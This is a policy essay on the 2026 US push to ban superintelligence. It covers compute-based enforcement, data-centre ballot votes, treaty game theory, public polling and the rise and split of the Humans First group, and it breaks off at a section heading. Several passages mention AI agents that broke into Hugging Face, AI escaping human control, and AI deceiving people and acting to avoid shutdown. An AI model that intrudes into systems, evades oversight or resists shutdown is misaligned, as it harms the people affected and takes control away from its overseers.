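Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference the Future of Life Institute organised in Washington on 15 September 2026. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) report in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that Sanders wants Congress to act, while Bannon would prefer Trump to use his executive powers. Bannon said legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while", because both the technology and "the bottomless pit abyss of the downside" are complicated.

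He has a point about the time. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, has said that lawmakers will "potentially" need to impose guardrails, but that writing a bill that could pass would take "some time". On the day of the Assembly, Johnson ruled out a moratorium on AI development, saying "We will lose the race."

A president can act quickly but can't do most of what the Act would do, because only Congress can create a cabinet department or a crime that carries 20 years in prison. An executive order can direct existing agencies, tighten export controls and set conditions for companies that want federal contracts, but the president or a successor can revoke it. In October 2023, Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office.

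Both routes depend on Trump until January 2029, because he could veto the Act. Bannon needs to persuade only Trump, who had called the danger "a hoax" the day before the Assembly. Sanders needs majorities in both chambers and then Trump's signature. He said from the stage that Trump's "ignorance" about AI was "truly embarrassing". Bannon, who spoke next, praised Sanders's summary of the risk and said the two had "a quite different opinion" of the president.

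Sanders and Bannon agreed that companies should not enforce the rules on themselves. That weekend, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay promising to rein in development of the most advanced systems, citing the July break-in and AI's growing ability to improve itself. He also asked for laws to make developers more open and encourage outside audits. Sanders called such pledges "a start, but it's not enough". Bannon suspected the executives of wanting the public to carry the risk, including future bailouts, while they kept the profits.

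### Why enforcement starts with chips

Developers need chips, data and good ideas to train a model. Data and ideas are easy to copy and hide, but advanced AI chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, and thousands of them running together use a lot of electricity. Officials can count the chips, which is why the Act, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and MIRI's draft agreement all set their limits in compute.

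The lower the limit on computation, the harder it is to enforce. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might get 40 per cent of that. Reaching the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in three months would take about 3,200 of these chips. The Hawley-Blumenthal threshold of 10²⁶ would take about 32,000, which with their cooling would use roughly as much electricity as 35,000 American homes, so a regulator could hardly overlook them. But MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ would take only 320 chips, which would fit in a large room. Newer chips do several times more work, so all these numbers will fall.

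Monitoring would probably begin with a register of who owns the chips, updated with each sale. Companies that rent out computing power would report customers who rented enough to approach the limit. Inspectors could compare a site's records with its electricity use, or chips could keep their own logs. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* notes that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill calls for proposals on "continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud inputs", so even that bill leaves the details for later.

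Counting training operations would not have caught the July attack, because the agents were models that had already been trained. It would also miss the step that Casar's skinny bill addresses. A company could use thousands of copies of a permitted model for AI research, running them on chips it had bought to serve customers. To notice this, officials would have to read records of what people and companies use AI for.

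### What libertarians could accept

One of the Declaration's five themes is personal liberty, so some signatories ought to worry about this. Reason has libertarian objections to the bill that go well beyond recklessness, and it jokes that saving humanity "naturally, requires creating a new Cabinet department".

A limit on large training runs would intrude on far fewer people than the age checks many parents want for chatbots. The limit would affect a few dozen companies at first, and an inspector counting chips would learn nothing about what anyone has asked a chatbot. According to the magazine Reason, a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors would require chatbot companies to freeze every account until its user proved their age, for example with a government ID or biometric data. Reason warns that a company could then link conversations to a verified person. A libertarian could therefore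 consistently support a ban on superintelligence and oppose the age checks.

She would find it harder to accept the Act's ban on possession, since enforcing it against individuals would mean searching their computers. MIRI's restrictions on research could make it a crime to publish some mathematics, which many Americans would regard as censorship. A law could meet some of these objections by requiring officials to get a warrant before reading what a customer did with rented chips, and by forbidding them to use chip records for anything else.

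People who fear extinction have a good reply to a libertarian who shares that fear. As chips get cheaper, the government will have to watch more people to enforce the same limit, so stopping a few companies now might avoid much wider surveillance later. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks the danger is imaginary and sees the limit as a licensing system whose officials answer to whoever is president.

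### Voting against data centres

Some voters have already begun to restrict compute, though for reasons other than stopping superintelligence. On 3 November 2026, 41 local measures in ten states proposed restrictions on building data centres, according to the CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026).

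Forty out of 41 is a remarkable result for any cause, but the votes took place only where somebody had put the question on the ballot, so they don't represent the whole country. The measures also varied in strength. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) covers outright bans, caps on megawatts, referendums on the zoning of a single site, and advisory questions, which only ask what voters think.

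Superintelligence doesn't seem to have been the main issue in the votes over data centres. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. In Texas, the incoming Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. The incoming senator, James Talarico, wants to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres that is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

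Sanders has tried to connect the two causes. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop construction of new data centres nationwide. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* describes the moratorium as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". It would last until Congress passed other laws. PolicyRisk's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* lists these laws as federal review of AI products, a share of AI's gains for workers, and a right for affected communities to reject new sites. Future centres would also have to avoid raising consumers' electricity bills. Congress could meet all these conditions without banning superintelligence.

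Bannon also opposes data centres, and Axios describes this opposition as a common cause between him and Sanders. The cause appeals to the coalition because a resident who dislikes the noise, a parent who dislikes chatbots and a scientist who fears extinction can all vote against a data centre for different reasons.

A building ban is a weak way to stop superintelligence, though, because it leaves existing data centres running. A single site that uses 100 megawatts could hold about 70,000 H100 chips, enough to reach the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about four days. Even if every town in America refused new construction, companies could still use their existing data centres to train models that the Act would pause.

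A ban would slow them later, since each generation of models has tended to need more computing power than the last. But it would restrict all computing alike. A company short of chips might protect its most advanced training run and ration the cheap services that hospitals and schools use, the opposite of what most signatories want.

Companies can also build elsewhere. A developer banned from one town can move to the next, a developer facing a statewide moratorium such as New York's can move to another state, and a national moratorium might push developers abroad, where American inspectors have no authority. A limit on training would be easier to enforce if the chips were in a few large American buildings with known owners, but local campaigns could scatter them among smaller sites.

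### A treaty or a quarantine

The Act's sponsors accept that a domestic ban isn't enough. The new department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. American policy would also include coordination with allies and "policies such as export controls" to prevent anyone from building it anywhere. Bannon and Sanders would each support about half of these measures.

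At the Assembly, Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted the United States to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating AI at home. Curi (2026) quotes him in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*: "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology."

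Sanders treats China as another country that a superintelligence could destroy, so its government has the same reason to stop as the American one. Bannon sees China as a rival that must not get the technology, and would have reason to quarantine it even if superintelligence were safe. He has also signed a call for a ban, so he presumably wants both, but his priorities would put the domestic rules second.

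Governments have combined embargoes with treaties before. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, while Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear missiles. A chip embargo could likewise help a treaty by slowing China during the talks and giving American negotiators something to offer.

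An embargo could also damage the treaty, which would depend on counting chips. Inspectors could fairly easily track chips that China had bought from American companies, since the sellers would have records. If an embargo pushes China to make its own, outsiders won't know how many exist. Beijing might also suspect that a country withholding chips wants to get ahead rather than to stop. Giving China chips in return for letting inspectors see how it used them would avoid both problems, but it would break the first of Bannon's rules.

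Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members accepted the cap on training. They would verify compliance by tracking chips and checking how owners used them. The draft would also limit research on ways to train large models without large clusters, since such methods would make cheating harder to detect. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that new methods of developing AI could weaken it.

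Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, has asked for much less. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Khanna called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", Roll Call reports. His statement didn't specify what would be inspected. A modest version might let each side confirm the size and electricity use of the other's largest data centres without seeing the models, which would reduce the risk of inspectors stealing secrets. But that would show only that a training run was possible. To learn whether one had happened, inspectors would have to see some records of what the chips had done. Such an agreement wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence, but it would test whether the two governments can check on each other at all.

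Under the Act, the United States would pause first and negotiate afterwards. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Their objection has some weight because Chinese models are only about three months behind American ones. However, a country that has stopped its own companies can ask others to stop without seeming to want the lead for itself.

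### Whether self-interest could hold a pause together

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that whether a country would be better off cheating on a treaty depends on how bad its government thinks losing control of AI would be. Critics usually say that every country would be better off cheating, so no treaty would last. Two of the researchers, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work for the Future of Life Institute, so the argument comes partly from the campaign itself, though anyone can check the mathematics.

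The model has two countries, and each chooses once between racing and pausing. A country that wins the race safely gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If anyone loses control of a superintelligence, both countries suffer a harm of size *C*. A racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing that catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI experts. A country that pauses takes no such risk but moves more slowly. The model also includes uncertainty about the technology, *σ*, and when *σ* is low, a small lead nearly decides the race.

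A mutual pause is stable if neither country would gain by breaking it. For each country this requires

*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *P* − 1

where *P* is the chance that its rival would win if both behaved alike. Suppose the countries are level, so *P* is 0.5, the winner takes everything, and *σ* is 0.1. Then *C* has to be at least 6.67 × 0.78 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. Both countries will keep to a pause if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good.

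That doesn't guarantee a pause, because each country might still race if it expected the other to. A mutual pause is the only stable outcome when *C* is above a second, usually higher threshold. The table gives both thresholds for several cases, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Situation | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is at least | It is the only stable outcome if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
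| Countries level, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| One country ahead, with a 73% chance of winning | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| One country far ahead, with a 95% chance | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Countries level, loser keeps 30% of the value | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Countries level, twice the uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each country would pause if it trusted the other to pause too. Roussel and colleagues call this the Trust world, and it is where inspections and treaties make the most difference. Below the lower threshold, both countries usually race, no matter how much they talk. But when one country is far ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing for a chance to overtake it.

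If Bannon's quarantine widened the American lead, the Chinese government would need to fear catastrophe more before it would keep to a pause, and its threshold would rise from 1.6 towards 3.9. But the United States would become more willing to pause whatever China did, so a quarantine might help if Washington used its lead to stop. Sharing the benefits would lower China's threshold to 0.8, which favours the sort of deal Bannon wants to rule out. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, because the model's measure of the gap between countries has no units and so can't be checked against, say, the three months that separate Chinese and American models.

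Trump's view of the race doesn't fit the model well, because the model uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. A country that takes little risk therefore also gains little speed, but someone who calls the danger a hoax thinks racing is both fast and safe. If the speed advantage stays the same and the risk of catastrophe falls to 1 per cent, the threshold for a stable pause between evenly matched countries rises from 1.6 to about 38.

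The researchers argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously. They cite the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the official safety institutes that several countries then founded. These are fair signs of concern, but signing a declaration or funding an institute is much easier for a government than stopping its companies. The model also depends on what the leaders of two countries privately believe, and this evidence shows only what officials were willing to say in public.

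The paper also lists simplifications that could change the results. The model includes only two countries, though more might be racing. It assumes that the race ends when one of them builds a superintelligence, but the loser might carry on and cause a catastrophe of its own. It also treats each country as a single decision-maker, though a president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the country's long-term interest. The paper also notes that a pause could be in both countries' interests and still fail because neither could verify that the other had paused.

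The biggest difficulty for this coalition is the definition of a pause. In the model, a country that pauses waits until it can build superintelligence safely, and it may still win. That matches the Statement's conditional ban and gives both governments something to gain later. The Act would ban superintelligence permanently and ask other countries to do the same. The model has no payoff for a world in which nobody ever builds superintelligence, so it can't show whether either government would accept a permanent ban. People who signed because they want humans to go on doing the world's work might prefer that world to winning, but Trump, who says that whoever wins superintelligence wins, presumably would not.

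## What voters say their reasons are

Many of the people who signed the Statement or the Declaration explained why. Most voters haven't had that chance. Pollsters usually ask them to rate a list of reasons, so their answers depend partly on which reasons the pollsters include.

### Rating a list of reasons

The Future of Life Institute had such a survey ready when it published the Statement. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm told them that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, a description similar to the one in the Statement's context paragraph. It then asked whether each of six risks was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

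In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 66 per cent of respondents thought human extinction was a good reason, and 66 per cent said the same of AI becoming impossible to control. The replacement of human decision-making and the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology each got 65 per cent, systems improving beyond human intervention got 64, and the transformation of society and its values got 61. The margin of error is 2.2 points, so the top five are practically tied.

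The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) nevertheless picks out "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons. "Replacement" here meant AI making decisions instead of people, not job losses. Unemployment and harm to children weren't on the list for superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette did ask whether mass unemployment was a good reason not to develop "expert-level" AI, meaning AI as good as skilled professionals, and 61 per cent thought it was.

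The same people also liked the arguments for developing superhuman AI. Of those surveyed, 67 per cent said solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to do so, and 66 per cent said the same of creating abundance. Someone can call every argument on both sides good, so the ratings don't show which reason would decide her view of a ban.

The campaign's figure of 64 per cent against developing superintelligence before it is safe comes from this survey. It combines the 30 per cent of adults who said nobody should *ever* develop it with the roughly 34 per cent who would allow it once it was safe. Nearly half of the people the campaign counts as supporting a conditional ban therefore seem to want a permanent one. They may think creating a superior mind is wrong in itself, or they may fear extinction and not trust any proof of safety. Bryson Gillette's report breaks them down by age, sex,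 education and use of AI, but not by reason.

A University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults, carried out a few days later, gives some idea of how common the moral objection is. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 per cent at least somewhat agreed that it is wrong to create AI regardless of the benefits, while almost half disagreed. The researchers had told respondents that AI includes self-driving cars and apps that recommend films, so the objection is very broad. We can't tell whether the people who hold it are the same sort of people who told Bryson Gillette "never".

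Knowledge of AI seems to matter too, though its effect depends on how one measures it. Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI can already do. Among the high scorers, 79 per cent found extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, against 48 per cent of the low scorers. But the test included questions on whether AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who had read the arguments about loss of control would know the expected answers. People who rated themselves as advanced or expert leaned the other way, and 46 per cent of them supported unrestricted development.

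### Agreeing to a ban

On 19 and 20 February 2026, shortly before publishing the Declaration, the Future of Life Institute asked 1,004 likely voters whether they agreed with its principles. Sixty-nine per cent agreed with the conditional ban on superintelligence, which was presented with both conditions, and 9 per cent disagreed, according to the institute's *New Poll* (2026). The ban got the least agreement of all the principles the institute reports testing this way. Eighty-five per cent agreed that people should be able to override AI systems, and 77 per cent agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment.

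These questions probably overstate support for every principle a little, because some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster asks. The institute also made people choose between two descriptions of the future, which avoids that problem. One description had human control, protected children, privacy, shared power and accountable companies. The other had fast progress, few rules, and safety left mainly to engineers. People preferred the first by 80 per cent to 10, and 73 per cent of Trump voters chose it. But someone who cared only about privacy, or only about her children, would also have chosen it, so the result doesn't show which reasons mattered to voters.

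In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's proposal, about a week after its announcement and before the sponsors unveiled the bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68 per cent supported a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence, while 25 per cent opposed them. Support was 72 per cent among Democrats and 63 per cent among Republicans.

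That is almost the same support as the conditional ban had in February, although this ban would be permanent. It's also more than twice the 30 per cent who chose "never" when Bryson Gillette also offered a conditional option. Most likely, many people who say yes to a ban are reacting to the general idea of stopping and haven't thought about how long it should last. Data for Progress also put the pause and the ban into one question, so people who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both.

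Bryson Gillette polled on the subject again in late September 2026, surveying 1,000 registered voters. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 per cent opposed *companies* building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. A nationalist who wants the Pentagon to build it could have given that answer. Sixty-one per cent expected people to keep little or no control over it.

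### Offering an alternative

The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling organisation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from volunteer online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. It asked them to choose between two policies at a time. The results in the table come from the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| The two options | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
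| A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or the same temporary ban | 66% to 21% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% to 21% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with AI rules | 38% to 47% |

Voters prefer a ban to doing nothing, but they strongly prefer standards to a ban. The institute concludes that support for the ban is more about voters rejecting the lack of regulation than calling for prohibition, which seems right for this question. Support for a local ban on data centres also fell by a third when the alternative included safety rules, transparency and help for workers, such as retraining. Local ballot measures don't usually offer voters that alternative.

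But the question made standards sound very good, because it described guardrails meant to stop people from using AI to create bioweapons and keep AI from evading human control. A ban adds little for anyone who believes companies can do that. MIRI doesn't believe they can, and nobody asked voters whether they believed it.

The ban in the survey was also broader than the Statement's. It would have stopped anything more powerful than the models of June 2026, so it resembles the Act's pause on advanced AI more than a ban on superintelligence. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it, and 8 per cent disagreed. That is close to the Statement's scientific condition. A voter can consistently want better chatbots under strict rules and want companies to stop before superintelligence. So these results count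 against the Act's pause, but not much against the Statement.

The AI Policy Institute has its own views on superintelligence. Its *New Polling* (2026) describes the institute's purpose as educating people about the need for public oversight to reduce "the catastrophic risks posed by superintelligence", and its sister organisation does advocacy. The institute publishes its full questions, and in 2023 it had YouGov repeat some of them and got similar answers. The options a poll offers can still affect its results. The Future of Life Institute asked about prohibition and found a majority for it, while the AI Policy Institute, which wanted to compare ways of regulating AI, found a majority for mandatory standards.

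Polls by organizations that aren't campaigning on the issue find similar views. In February 2026, 63 per cent of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). An AP-NORC poll in October found 64 per cent (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

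Poll results seem to depend more on whether the question mentions a downside or a benefit than on who sponsored the poll. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, found that 79 per cent of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57 per cent wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress" (*Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules*, 2025). The questions differ in other ways, so the mention of slower progress may not explain the whole gap.

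In August 2026, Rutgers University found that 59 per cent of respondents favoured strict regulation and 25 per cent favoured minimal regulation. This lead is much smaller than the 78 to 8 that the AI Policy Institute found, probably because the Rutgers question gave promoting innovation as a reason to choose minimal regulation (Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026)).

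Mentioning China doesn't always help the argument for faster AI development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The voters agreed much less about who should regulate AI, which a law would have to specify.

### From present harms to catastrophe

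Campaigners also want to know which reasons persuade people who haven't made up their minds. The research firm Engagious tested this in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down to show how much they like each part of a message as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) omits scores and the number of participants, and focus groups aren't random samples, so the findings are only suggestive.

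The message began with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then turned to AI systems escaping control, people causing a catastrophe with AI, people using it to control others, and AI threatening humanity on its own. It ended with six policies: government testing for dangerous abilities, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch", stronger export controls on chips, state laws if Congress did nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

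In the July round, the catastrophe part relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". The story gave people who had thought the dangers were fearmongering a real example.

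Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so the Hugging Face story may not be the only reason it did better. The new version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and people responded by naming films. AI users didn't think it was making them dumber, so Engagious replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. That worked much better, slightly more so with liberals, although the argument sounds religious.

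In July, participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which is encouraging for a coalition that doesn't agree on reasons. But none of the six is a ban on superintelligence, and most would help with several dangers at once, so a parent and a computer scientist can want a kill switch for different reasons. The test doesn't show whether people who aren't worried about catastrophe would also support a ban.

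The groups also had different doubts about government. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as an idea but grudgingly accepted specific measures. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". Some conservative men worried that the United States would restrain itself while China carried on. Most of them wanted a binding international agreement, a position closer to Brendan Steinhauser's than to Trump's.

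People outside focus groups also worry about extinction, but it isn't their main fear. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others, a worry Bengio shares.

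### Party and age

Democrats and Republicans see about the same amount of danger from AI. In the Wisconsin survey, 49 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. They differ more about what the government should do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that, among 1,330 adult citizens surveyed in February and March 2026, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among people with jobs, half of Democrats and 32 per cent of Republicans worried about losing work or hours to AI.

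The AI Policy Institute found that 72 per cent of Republicans supported export controls on AI, compared with 61 per cent of Democrats, the widest party gap in its survey. The party differences fit the reasons that politicians on each side give, with the left talking more about work and the right more about China. Still, each policy had a majority in both parties.

The Institute for Family Studies, which endorsed the Declaration, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, mainly in six states, five of them Republican, and also had a national sample. The survey, reported in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), showed people quotations without naming the speakers. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44 per cent agreed with Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man and installs "a rich and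 powerful elite". Hardly anybody is against moral discernment, while Hawley's sentence makes several accusations that a person could reject, so the gap doesn't show that the religious reason is more popular than the populist one.

Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment on voting. They told each person about a Republican or Democratic candidate's position on AI, choosing the party and the position at random, and asked whether this made the person more or less likely to support the candidate. Wanting to make companies liable for harm to children helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Wanting to stop states from regulating AI hurt Republican candidates in the most Republican states. The researchers warn against taking people's predictions of their own votes too literally, and they didn't test a candidate who wanted to ban superintelligence.

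The polls are less clear on age. The AI Policy Institute found that 73 per cent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 per cent of those under 35. In the Wisconsin survey, the youngest adults were the most likely to call AI very risky for society, at 57 per cent, and the oldest were the least likely, at 44 per cent. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that in the Bentley-Gallup survey, nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults. Gallup (2026) says the recent turn against AI is especially strong among the young.

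Part of the explanation is probably how the question was worded. The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they were more excited or more concerned, and more than twice as many young voters as old ones were mainly excited. Young voters can think AI is dangerous and still look forward to some of it. They may also have different worries. Generation Z was the most pessimistic generation about jobs in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in March. Older people seem more willing to forbid the technology, since 45 per cent of those who told Bryson Gillette "never" or "not until it is safe" were 55 or over. Young people who fear for their careers may want help finding work more than a ban, but none of these polls tested that.

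### Whether the reason changes the policy

The best academic evidence on bans comes from a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, reported in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Agreement with banning the development of AI smarter than humans averaged 4.66. Agreement with a global ban on developing sentient AI averaged slightly more, 4.82, which suggests some sympathy for the Declaration's principle that nobody should design systems that deserve personhood. Justin Bullock, who led the study, later endorsed the Declaration.

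People who thought AI was more dangerous were more likely to support bans. Among people with similar backgrounds and similar trust in government and AI, an increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with 0.59 of a standard deviation more support, by far the strongest relationship the researchers found. People who trusted governments to regulate AI also supported bans more, which is a problem for a campaign that recruits people who distrust Washington. Conservatives supported bans slightly more than liberals did, but this difference largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for perceived risk.

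The survey's measure of risk can't separate the reasons, because it averages four statements, about extinction, harm to oneself, harm to Americans and harm to future generations. The statement that AI is likely to cause extinction averaged 3.86, just below the neutral point of 4, while the one about harm to future generations averaged 5.07. The typical respondent leaned towards a ban without thinking extinction was likely. The figures also show only that perceived risk and support for a ban go together, and someone who already disliked AI for another reason might well report both.

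Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to testing how people choose. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary regulations and asked which they preferred. Each regulation favoured safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random, so they could measure how much each one affected the choice.

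Safety mattered most to people. They chose regulations that favoured it 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation, and people who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly. People who thought countries should cooperate even if they lose some sovereignty had a stronger preference for international rules. Whether people were on the left or the right made no difference to either choice. Beliefs about danger and sovereignty therefore lead people to different policies. Americans overall had no clear preference between national and international rules, while people in China preferred national ones, which may make a treaty harder to reach.

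Lundgren and Tallberg also asked separately about AI at work, in policing and in war. People preferred government authority over company authority for police and military AI, but had no clear preference between them for workplace AI. This is some evidence that the remedy people want depends on the type of harm. It also suggests that workers may be more willing than the unions' leaders to let companies write the rules. But people could choose only among regulations, not a ban.

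In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,500 adults in March 2026, people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were relatively more likely to want to restrict it (CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026)). But people who see more risk in AI don't always want more restrictions. In a study of nine countries, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), they were more supportive of military AI, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suggest that some people who call AI risky may mean that it is important. Another possibility is that people who fear a weapon want their own army to have it, as Trump does with superintelligence. Even so, people in the study clearly objected to AI using lethal force without human oversight.

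Voters sometimes want the same remedy for very different harms. When Toscano and Stone asked whether companies should face major fines, 70 per cent said yes if an AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 69 per cent if it went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70 per cent if it gave instructions to a terrorist. But liability is a remedy for harm that has already happened, so it would be useless after an extinction.

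No survey here shows that people who fear extinction, unemployment or harm to children would choose different bans on superintelligence. A pollster would have to ask each person for her main reason, then have her choose between a ban that ends when scientists are satisfied, a permanent ban, and rules for today's AI with no ban. Bryson Gillette already has some of the data, because it asked the same 2,000 people to rate the reasons and to say whether anyone should ever build superhuman AI. It could compare the ratings given by the 30 per cent who said "never" with those given by people who would accept a safe one. The comparison might not reveal much, because people who call nearly every reason a good one are hard to sort by reason.

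## What happened when the groups had to act together

People can give a pollster the same answer for different reasons without ever having to work together. Humans First, the group behind the May letter asking Trump to test AI models before release, tried to bring such people together. It started this year with a left wing and a right wing, and broke up a month after both wings met in a New York church hall.

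### One organisation, two wings

The idea came partly from Joe Allen, the campaigner against transhumanism, who was then working on Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme. He wanted to recruit Bannon's audience along with disaffected liberals. Allen never believed that AI would kill everyone, but he thought the warnings were compelling enough to start a social movement. According to Transformer, he began discussing the idea in the summer of 2025 with the leaders of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023. In January 2026 two of the Center's staff incorporated what became Humans First, and the Center lent it money to start.

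Amy Kremer led the conservative wing, and Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organised events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the progressive one. Their reasons differed from the Center's. Kremer told the Washington Examiner's political newsletter (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that stories of chatbots manipulating children had drawn her in. Organisers on the left talked mostly about billionaires.

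About 75 people came to an event at St Michael's Church in Manhattan in March. One of the organisers was Jeremy Ornstein, who had made his name in the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that opposed Trump. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes an audience that included AI engineers worried about human creativity and neighbours worried about their electricity bills. The organising group's main campaign at the time asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies and their investors. Its MAGA and progressive wings could both support that without agreeing about superintelligence.

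Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared an essay attacking Humans First as "a censorship power play". His post got more than 21 million views. A month later the group announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer.

Kremer's explanation is that the left and the right talk and organise too differently to share an organisation. Her supporters voted for Trump and McCoy's didn't, and she thinks a movement's members have to trust the people they work with. She doesn't mention any disagreement over what to demand of AI companies. If she is right, people with different reasons could agree on a demand and still be unable to belong to the same group.

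Transformer suspects that the attacks from Sacks and others mattered too, because Trump distrusts groups that are friendly with Democrats. The two explanations are compatible, since a conservative who wanted to influence Trump had a practical reason to leave her progressive colleagues even if she got on with them.

Allen, who wanted no party at all, left. By late summer McCoy had gone, Kremer's group had new staff and plans for a bus tour, and the left wing was still trying to become a separate organisation.

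### The charge that it was a front

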